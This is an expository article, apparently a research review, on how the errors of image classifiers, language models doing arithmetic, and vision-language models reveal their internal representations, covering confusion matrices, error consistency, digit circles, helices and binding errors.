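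The split between natural and man-made things was clear after the first epoch, which fits the theory that networks learn broad distinctions first. The unequal sizes of the two groups explain part of this result, however. In a vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to images, the probes' accuracy at early layers rose and then fell as training continued. More confusions at an early layer therefore don't mean that the network as a whole is getting worse.

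### Do confused classes share features?

If confusions reveal shared features, then classes that share more features should be confused more often. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) counted the shared features in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They replaced the last layer of networks trained on ImageNet with one that uses only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 hidden units for each class, and each of these units counts as one feature. A standard ResNet-50 limited to 10 units per class had an accuracy of 70%, compared with 74% with its original last layer.

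The more features two classes shared in the new layer, the more often the network confused them. Piers and suspension bridges, for example, had several features in common, and the confusion rates in the two directions were 16% and 24%. The formula for the logits explains why this should happen. The lead of a wrong answer p over the right answer l is

z_p − z_l = Σ_k (W_pk − W_lk) h_k + b_p − b_l

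where h_k is the activation of feature k and W_pk is its weight for answer p. A feature with the same weight for both answers contributes nothing to the difference, so the network has to separate the two classes with whatever features remain.

For each misclassified image, Wong and colleagues also found the single feature that contributed most to the wrong answer's lead and set it to zero. This corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images, in a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the figure for ImageNet at over 30%. Many errors came from something visible in the image, since people who saw a misclassified image and a picture of the feature responsible, but no class names, judged that the feature was present in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

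The 26% figure probably overstates how often a single feature is the whole cause. Wong and colleagues chose each feature after seeing the error, and removing the largest contribution to a wrong answer will reverse any narrow lead. The check also works from known features to confusions, so a researcher who knew only that the network confuses piers with suspension bridges could not tell which features the two classes share.

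### When a confusion describes the labels

GRAPHIC found that at an early layer of the ResNet-50, the probe often mistook flatfish for men, but not men for flatfish. This confusion has little to do with how flatfish or men look. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. A map that put flatfish next to men would accurately reflect that they appear together in the photographs, but it would wrongly suggest that they look alike.

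Labels can have the same effect even if every photograph shows a single object. Suppose a data set labels 70 of 100 equally ambiguous photographs of toddlers "baby" and the other 30 "boy". A well-calibrated network, whose probabilities match how often each label is correct, gives every photograph 0.7 for "baby" and 0.3 for "boy". The 70 photographs labeled "baby" contribute 70 × 0.3 = 21 to the baby–boy cell of the table of probabilities, and the 30 labeled "boy" contribute 30 × 0.7 = 21 to the boy–baby cell.

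The same holds in general. Let P(i|x) be the probability that image x carries label i, and suppose that the network's probabilities match these exactly. The total in the cell for label i and answer j, as a share of all images, is

M_ij = average over images of P(i|x) P(j|x)

This table is symmetric and contains no information about the network, because every network that had learned the labels this well would produce it, whatever its internal geometry. Real networks learn the labels less well, and only their departures from the table can show how they differ from one another.

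The network's single best answer, however, is "baby" for all 100 toddlers. It therefore makes 30 errors in one direction and none in the other, although the ambiguity in the labels is even.

Fröhlich and colleagues tested the labels by asking 31 people to sort the CIFAR-100 test images of men, women, boys, girls and babies. People disagreed with the labels less often than the network did, but they also mixed up boys, girls and babies. Older comparisons found that people and networks also confuse similar classes in ordinary photographs. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people confused bears, cats and dogs, and the network VGG-16 had nearly the same confusion matrix. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reports that the more accurate networks had confusion matrices close to the human one. It also sorted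 the images by difficulty, and people confused no classes on the easiest ones. Any competent observer would make the same confusions on ambiguous images, so these matches are weak evidence that people and networks represent the classes alike.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having several people label each test image and setting aside those on which they disagree. They can also change the property they suspect of causing the confusion. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that CIFAR-100 mostly shows maples with red or yellow leaves and oaks with green ones, and that the network often confused the two. They recoloured the leaves in five images of each tree. The network then correctly classified one maple that it had called an oak, and it gave all five oaks a lower probability of being oaks. The test used only ten images, but it showed that the network uses leaf colour, which the confusion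 matrix could not show.

### Errors on the same images

Because confusion matrices pool single trials, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, which compares two observers image by image. It measures how often both are right or both are wrong, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),  with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. If the accuracies are 80% and 70%, chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. An observed agreement of 0.80 then gives κ = 0.18/0.38 = 0.47.

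Geirhos and colleagues' test images included some that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. In one comparison, κ between two networks of different designs was 0.793. The researchers concluded that the networks use strategies similar to one another's but different from people's.

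More recent work supports the gap between people and networks but makes it harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about images, the best models reached about 0.4, while one person's agreement with the other participants was as high as 0.63. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), where κ averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed an earlier benchmark and confirmed that people agree more with each other than with models, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the models reliably.

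Differences in accuracy also limit κ. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 55%, they can agree on at most 60% of the images, while chance agreement is 54.5%, so κ can be at most 0.12. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks to such differences, and the high agreement between networks to biases in how they turn activations into answers. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ with people necessarily approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. A falling κ may therefore mean only that the model has become more accurate.

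High agreement shows that the errors have some common cause, but the cause may lie outside both observers. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong. Two networks classify all of these mislabeled images correctly, so both are marked wrong on them. Each network also misclassifies a random 5% of the remaining images, independently of the other. Both have an accuracy of about 90%, and their κ is 0.49, although they share no weakness. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. Two networks could fail on exactly the same images, reach a κ of 1, and have confusion matrices with no wrong answers in common.

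### One-way confusions

Tversky objected to maps because similarity can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared this asymmetry in people and networks. They used existing answers, including about 83,000 human trials, to photographs in 16 classes under 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, rotation and reduced contrast. For each confusion matrix, they measured breadth, the share of the 120 class pairs for which the two directions have different confusion rates, and strength, the average difference among those pairs.

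Breadth averaged 0.712 in people and 0.535 in networks, while strength was 0.042 in people and 0.141 in networks. People had small asymmetries in many pairs, and networks had large ones in fewer pairs. Training on distorted images changed the networks' strength far more than their breadth:

| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled | 0.71 | 0.042 | 56% |
| Three standard networks | 0.45–0.46 | 0.12–0.15 | 50–52% |
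| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 | 79% |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.58 | 0.025 | 78% |

The breadth figures are hard to compare because breadth counts a pair of classes as asymmetric if the two measured confusion rates differ at all, even by chance. Suppose an observer confuses two classes at the same true rate of 2% in each direction. With 10 trials per class, the two counts differ only 30% of the time, mostly because both are usually zero. With 100 trials per class, they differ 79% of the time. A symmetric observer would therefore have a breadth of 0.30 or 0.79, depending only on the number of trials.

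Caglar and colleagues ran a control that confirms the problem. When they thinned the pooled human answers to the number one person gave, breadth fell to 0.33, about the level of individual observers and lower than the networks' 0.535. That drop is roughly twice the original gap between people and networks. In a second comparison, with 15 newer networks, breadth was 0.92 for people and 0.45 to 0.72 for the networks, but the human matrices had about 308 trials per class and the networks' only 77. Testing whether people's asymmetries are broader requires a comparison with equal numbers of trials and errors.

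The difference in strength is more secure. Every individual observer had a strength between 0.024 and 0.043, well below that of the standard networks. However, part of the difference could come from how the observers choose their answers. In the toddler example, a network that always gives its most probable answer turns an ambiguity that runs both ways into a one-way confusion, whereas a person who says "baby" 70% of the time and "boy" 30% of the time does not. Researchers could test this by sampling the networks' answers from their softmax probabilities and measuring strength again.

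Caglar and colleagues also fitted each matrix with a model from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that asks how much information a channel must carry to keep the average cost of its errors below a given level. If ρ_ij is the cost of giving answer j to item i, the best channel gives that answer with probability

q(j|i) ∝ p(j) exp(−λ ρ_ij)

where p(j) is the overall frequency of answer j and λ sets how much the costs matter. This has the form of the similarity choice model, with p(j) as the bias and exp(−λρ_ij) as the similarity, except that the costs may be asymmetric. Raising λ lowers the average cost but requires more information. For two equally common classes and a cost of 1 per error, an error rate of 25% requires 0.19 bits per image, and a rate of 10% requires 0.53 bits. Plotting information against cost gives a curve, which Caglar and colleagues summarised by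 its steepness, its unevenness and the area under it.

Networks with more asymmetric confusions tended to have a smaller area under the curve. For networks trained on distorted images, the correlation was −0.73. But accuracy affects both quantities. When Caglar and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation became positive for the distortion-trained networks, and neither people nor the standard networks showed a reliable relation. They conclude that accuracy largely explains the original correlations.

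They do not claim to recover the costs themselves, which their method could not do reliably in simulations. In 1,800 runs, they chose a table of costs, generated confusions from it, and tried to infer the table from the confusions. When the asymmetries were weak and widespread, the inferred asymmetric part of the costs correlated with the true one at up to about 0.4. When a few classes attracted most of the errors, the pattern most typical of networks, the correlation was about zero at every setting. The symmetric part also became harder to recover as asymmetry grew, and larger samples didn't help.

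### Errors provoked by damaged images

Most of these comparisons rely on distorted images, because networks make too few errors on clear ones. The distortion also changes which errors they make. Caglar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found about 24 errors per class both with heavy noise and with very low contrast. The most common wrong answer for a class accounted for 18% of its errors on average with noise and 58% with low contrast. The two confusion matrices would give quite different maps, even though they came from the same network and photographs.

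In the 16-class data, the classes that drew the most errors also changed with the distortion. A ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" or "keyboard" when the images contained random noise, and "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when a filter left only fine detail. Each network had one class that drew the most errors more often than any other, but it did so in only 21% to 46% of conditions, depending on the network, compared with 73% for people. The networks' most common wrong answers probably depend on where the distortion pushes the activations, and need not reflect any resemblance between the classes in clear images.

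The square-root formula for similarity can't correct for this when the confusions run in only one direction. If a network labels 40% of noisy bear images "dog" but never labels a noisy dog image "bear", the formula puts the two classes infinitely far apart.

A confusion is better evidence of how the network represents clear images if it appears under several unrelated distortions and persists as each one weakens. The softmax probabilities for clear images should then show the same pattern, even where the network classifies them correctly. Researchers who have the activations can also check whether those for noisy images of bears are close to those for clear images of dogs or in a region that no clear image occupies.

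## What do wrong sums reveal about how language models store numbers?

Arithmetic avoids two of the problems with photographs. The right answer is never in doubt, and language models get some long sums wrong even when the input is undistorted. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) noticed a pattern in such errors, used it to infer how the models store numbers, and then tested the inference on the models' activations.

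### Wrong by tens and hundreds

Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, was tested on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals of up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, for example, the wrong answers 823 and 633 are more likely than 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but it needed longer sums before it made enough errors to reveal it.

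Suppose instead that the model stored each number as a position on a line and added the positions. Noise would shift the total, and small shifts would be more common than large ones. If the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the answer 834 would be seven times as likely as 823, and 633 would practically never occur. More noise would bring the likelihoods of 834 and 823 closer together but could not make 823 the more likely answer. At most about one error in ten would be a multiple of 10.

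Noise that affects each digit separately fits better. If each digit of a three-digit answer independently has a 19% chance of being wrong, 53% of the answers are right and 80% of the wrong ones have one wrong digit. Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums right when it adds seven two-digit numbers, so independent digit errors are roughly consistent with its results.

In a second task, Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. These errors are also evidence against the model storing numbers on a number line, where a difference of several hundred should be much easier to detect than a difference of a few units.

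### Circles for digits

If the model stores digits separately, a probe should be able to recover them. Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit, which maps the activations to two coordinates and aims to place digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits then lie 36° apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0, and the angle gives the digit. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, accuracy was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B.

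When the test was repeated with the same numbers written in other bases, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%. Small bases are at a disadvantage because their numbers have more digits, and the probes must get every digit right. For example, 1,999 has eleven digits in base 2. But it has four in both base 9 and base 10, so the number of digits can't explain the whole gap. Base 5 did better than most, which makes sense because a number's last decimal digit determines its last digit in base 5. In base 2,000, where each number is a single point on the dial, accuracy was below 1%. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on that dial, so this failure shows that the probe could not recover the exact value, but the model may still encode a number's rough size.

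Levy and Geva then changed the activations. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts that added zero to a number, which it normally answers by repeating the number. At the third layer, they reversed the two directions that a digit's probe uses. This turns the dial by half a circle and should add 5 to the digit, so that 375 becomes 325 when they turn the tens digit. They did this for every number from 0 to 999:

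| Digit turned | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" means within about one step of the digit in question. This standard is lenient for the hundreds digit, because a random number would fall within 100 of the target about one time in five. A random number would meet the standard for the units digit less than 1% of the time. A comparable intervention that treated numbers as positions on a line produced the exact target in under 1% of cases.

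The digit circles therefore affect the output, but at least 85% of the attempts missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or that some information has already moved on by the third layer. The intervention may also have been too strong, because they multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, and this may produce activations that never occur normally. The experiment also does not show that errors in seven-number sums arise in these circles, because adding zero tests how the model copies a number.

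### Similarity judgements give a different map

A language model's similarity ratings can also show how it arranges numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. Edit distance counts the character changes, additions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Logarithmic distance depends on the ratio between the numbers, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

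Together, the two distances explained 73% of the variance in the ratings on average. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. The share for edit distance rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers. The models thus mixed the two kinds of similarity even when the prompt favoured one.

These ratings would not have predicted the errors in sums. The numbers 834, 823 and 633 are all one edit away from 833, and 834 is the closest in size, so any combination of edit distance and numerical distance makes it the most similar. Yet 834 is the least likely wrong answer of the three. Tomić and Bays found a comparable mismatch between people's similarity judgments and their memory errors. In the models, part of the reason may be that addition itself introduces errors. Only the units column never receives a carry, which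 could make the last digit the least likely to be wrong.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the geometry directly. They studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

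The first term is a straight line and the others are circles on which numbers repeat after T steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix. It places some distant numbers close together, as the angles between 23 and two other numbers show:

| Period of the circle | From 23 to 24 | From 23 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
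| 5 | 72° | 0° |
| 10 | 36° | 0° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 36° |

On three of the four circles, 33 and 23 are at the same point. A model that reads its answer from such a structure should miss by 10 more often than by 1. GPT-J answered 19.5% of the problems incorrectly, and more than half of those answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found support for the helix by intervening on the model's activations. They took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. The increase was up to 7.21 when they used only the fitted helix, and up to 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many adjustable terms. However, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions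 when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. The activations probably contain further structure that matters for those tasks. The evidence that the model builds a helix for the sum was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

Their results also suggest why a line alone would not be enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variance. But for sums of up to 100, adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. By a rough calculation, the remaining 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 for each number and 2.2 for the sum of two numbers. If the errors are normally distributed, the sum is within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

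The helix complicates the interpretation of Levy and Geva's probes, because a probe would find the tens digit even if the model stored no separate tens digit. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 20 to 29 occupy the arc from 72° to 104.4°. On a dial for the tens digit, they are all at 72°. A probe can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, which puts every number within 16.2° of the mark for its tens digit. The marks are 36° apart, so the nearest mark always gives the correct tens digit.

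### Failed carries and tokens

Carrying mistakes also produce errors of 10 and 100. In the sum that equals 833, the units add up to 23, so 2 should carry into the tens. Carrying 1 instead gives 823. The answer 633 is harder to explain this way, because only 1 carries into the hundreds, and dropping it gives 733.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models estimate the carry into each column from only the next column to the right. When four numbers are added, that next column can itself receive a carry of up to 3, so a column sum of 17 might carry 1 or 2. Any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is uncertain in the same way. Under this rule, the first digit of the answer should be right 97% of the time for two numbers and 88% for four. With the seven numbers in Levy and Geva's sums, the carry can be as high as 6, so any column sum ending in 4 or more is uncertain.

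Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carries caused GPT-J's errors. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, since only these sums require a carry. But such sums were not significantly more common among those errors than among GPT-J's other errors. Instead, GPT-J's logits rose and fell with a period of 10 across the possible answers, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one also had high logits. The logits also tended to decline towards larger numbers, which fits the excess of answers that were too low.

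In a newer model, carries do seem to be responsible. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, which writes the answer digit by digit, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For 123 + 392 + 136, the potential at the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, a potential of 1.51 almost never crosses a whole number, but a potential of 1.95 rises above 2 in 31% of cases, making the digit too large by 1. Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number.

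This account combines digits with a noisy number line that represents the carry, so a small shift along the line can change the answer by 10, 100 or much more. Levy and Geva's argument rules out a noisy number line for the whole answer, but not for the carry. Wen and colleagues also decoded the correct digit from activations that led to a wrong one, and they used the decoded column sums and carry potentials to correct many of the errors.

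Tokenisation, the way a model divides text into tokens, could also cause errors that seem to follow the digits, but it can't fully explain Levy and Geva's results. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so it produces a three-digit answer in one step, whereas Mistral 7B has one token per digit. The circular probes worked equally well on both. Those probes, trained on numerals, also identified up to 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" written as words. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar circular arrangement of digits in the deeper layers of a third model, Gemma 2 2B.

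In much longer sums, however, the errors clearly reflect how models split numbers into tokens. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Models also commonly added the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The shift was most often three places for Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use three-digit tokens, and one place for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use single-digit tokens. A researcher who saw only the pattern of threes might conclude that a model stores numbers in base 1,000, but the pattern may instead come from how the model lines up tokens.

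Most errors were either shifted numbers or wrong carries in borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already made far fewer errors when it could run code. The carry errors are still informative because they were largely independent of one another. If a model fails at each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 46% when p = 0.05 and n = 15.

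Errors of exactly 10 or 100 are evidence against a model storing numbers on a simple number line, but they do not identify a single alternative. In GPT-J they seem to arise when the model reads out the answer, and in Qwen3-4B when it estimates a carry. Telling these causes apart requires a further comparison, such as whether the errors depend on the digits in the column to the right.

### Clocks and pizzas

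In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers can train small networks on this task and describe their logits with exact formulas. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two different algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle, with an angle k between neighbours. The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c the logit

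cos(k(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and this distance multiplies every logit:

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

Take addition modulo 12 with k = 30°, and four pairs of numbers that add up to 8. The logits for the right answer and for the neighbouring answer 9 are:

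| Sum | Clock, 8 | Clock, 9 | Pizza, 8 | Pizza, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A clock network's logits depend only on the total. In a pizza network, the right answer's lead shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It vanishes for 1 + 7 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the circle's centre. With a little noise in the logits, a clock network would make errors equally often on all four sums, while a pizza network would make most of its errors on 1 + 7.

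The trained networks make almost no errors, however, because they use several circles with different values of k, and a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed all but one circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for some differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

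The logits of an intact network can point to the wrong algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the full logits of a pizza network, and the pizza formula only 86%. The reason is a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which adds a multiple of

−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c))

This term is positive exactly where the pizza algorithm is weakest. If it has a weight of 0.3, the right answer's logits in the four example sums become 0.70, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.30, which are much more even. Yip and colleagues had to separate the contributions inside the network to see that the main part still followed the pizza formula.

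Whether clock and pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle in the network supports a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer has strong support from all the circles. The match is approximate because the circles need not correspond to exact divisors, and 59 has none except 1 and itself.

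To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the responses of individual units with simple waves in networks of both types, and the networks kept their accuracy under a wide range of training conditions. Their account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' more detailed description of how a network combines two numbers on one circle. The clock and pizza algorithms should also share some errors. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues isolated, consecutive numbers are 17/59 of a turn apart. Seven such steps make two full turns plus 1/59, so the wrong answers closest to the right one on that circle are off by 7. A network with only this circle would tend to miss by 7 whichever algorithm it used, so the size of its errors could not distinguish the two.

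### Parity in multiplication

The Chinese remainder theorem also applies to decimal digits, because the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine a digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model that encoded the remainder for 2 more reliably than the remainder for 5 would give wrong digits that are still correctly odd or even.

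In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and found such errors. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one in 92.7% of cases. Random guessing would give 44.4%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match the correct one in this way. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but about 45% for Llama 3.2 3B and 44% for Gemma 4 E2B. Wen and colleagues' carry model did not fit these errors, and for Qwen3.5-2B it predicted them less well than assuming a constant error rate.

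Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B encodes whether a digit is odd or even more robustly than the digit itself, which would fit the circle with period 2 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. They have not yet tested this inside the model. A simpler mistake could explain the weaker results of the two smaller Qwen models. Suppose a model multiplies two two-digit numbers but misreads the tens digit of one of them. The tens digit of the product then changes by the size of the misreading times the last digit of the other number, which is even if either of those two values is even. If all misreadings are equally likely, about 66% of the wrong tens digits are still correctly odd or even, which is close to the smaller models' results but far below 92.7%. To test the suggestion about Qwen3.5-2B, researchers could reverse only the period-2 direction and check whether odd tens digits become even.

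## Do overlapping features explain which things a model mixes up?

The errors language models make in addition suggest that they represent a number by several properties, such as its rough size and its last digit. A vision-language model may similarly represent an object by properties such as its colour and shape. If so, when a picture contains several objects, the model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

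### Swapped features

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980 that people bind features by attending to one object at a time. People who have to answer quickly, or whose attention is overloaded, sometimes combine features of different objects. They may report a red circle when the picture contained a red square and a green circle. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt called these errors illusory conjunctions in 1982.

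A simple code would produce the same errors in a network. Suppose the network represents each object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape, and represents the scene by adding up the objects. Two different scenes then produce the same state:

(red + square) + (green + circle) = (red + circle) + (green + square)

By Brindley's rule, no later layer could tell them apart. The network could avoid this by giving each combination its own unrelated vector. But six colours and six shapes would then need 36 vectors instead of 12, and nothing the network learned about red squares would carry over to red circles.

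Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that binding errors imply that a model combines shared features, because a model with a separate code for each combination of features would have no binding problem. Their evidence comes from the behaviour of four models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

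In one test, the models had to detect whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. But when the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right, however many circles there were. The number of objects therefore can't explain the errors by itself.

In another test, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects in each scene that could produce an illusory conjunction. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, because the model might report a yellow X. The descriptions contained more errors when the scene had more of these sets, but the error count included every kind of mistake, not just swapped features.

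In a counting test, accuracy dropped sharply once there were six or more objects, and was lowest when all the objects were identical. Swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so the errors in that case are not binding errors in the strict sense. They suggest that objects with similar representations interfere with each other more generally.

Campbell and colleagues also reduced the opportunity for interference by putting each pair of objects in a separate image. GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all the features then rose from 85% to 100%. This supports their account, though separate images may also give the model more detail about each pair.

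Binding errors are evidence only that objects share part of their code, and the rest may still be specific to each combination of features. Suppose a network represents each object as the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for its colour, one for its shape and one for that particular combination, scaled so that the sum has length 1. The state for a red square and a green circle is then 1.15 away from the state for a red circle and a green square, and 2.00 away from the state for a blue triangle and a yellow star. The network can distinguish all three scenes, but with some noise it will confuse the first two most often.

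### Looking for the shared features

Campbell and colleagues could not look inside the models they tested. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did so with three models whose weights are public: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they made 81 images of a single object in different positions. They recorded the activations that the vision encoder passes to the language model, averaged them, subtracted the average over all combinations and scaled the result to length 1:

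v_c = (μ_c − μ) / |μ_c − μ|

Here μ_c is the average for combination c and μ is the overall average. They call v_c a concept vector. Two concept vectors were more similar if their objects shared a colour or a shape, and it hardly mattered which colour or shape. Shared features would produce this pattern. But a red square and a red circle also share red pixels, so an untrained network would again be a useful control.

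Steering is better evidence because it tests whether the model uses these directions. To turn concept A into concept B, Savietto and colleagues changed the activations h at every image position:

h′ = h − (h·v_A) v_A + (h·v_A) v_B

This removes the part of h that points along v_A and adds an equal amount along v_B. They made colour vectors from drawings of single shapes and used them on 60 photographs. With the vectors for red and blue, for example, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue. The success rates were:

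| What they changed | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawings | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shape, in photographs | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

When colour and shape were tested together, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object correctly. The colour result strongly supports a shared feature, since the same direction works for roses and drawn squares. The evidence for shape is much weaker, and Savietto and colleagues suggest this is because drawn shapes are too unlike the shapes of real objects.

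They also tried directions from probes that detected the colours in drawings almost perfectly. These directions changed the reported colour in only 3.7% of attempts in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, so a model doesn't necessarily rely on a direction that reveals a colour.

### Searching among similar objects

Savietto and colleagues then used the concept vectors to predict how accurately a model could tell whether a picture of up to 40 objects contained a target, such as a purple heart. For each picture, they found the non-target object whose concept vector had the highest cosine with the target's. They then binned the trials by this cosine. Accuracy was lower in bins where this closest distractor was more similar to the target, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

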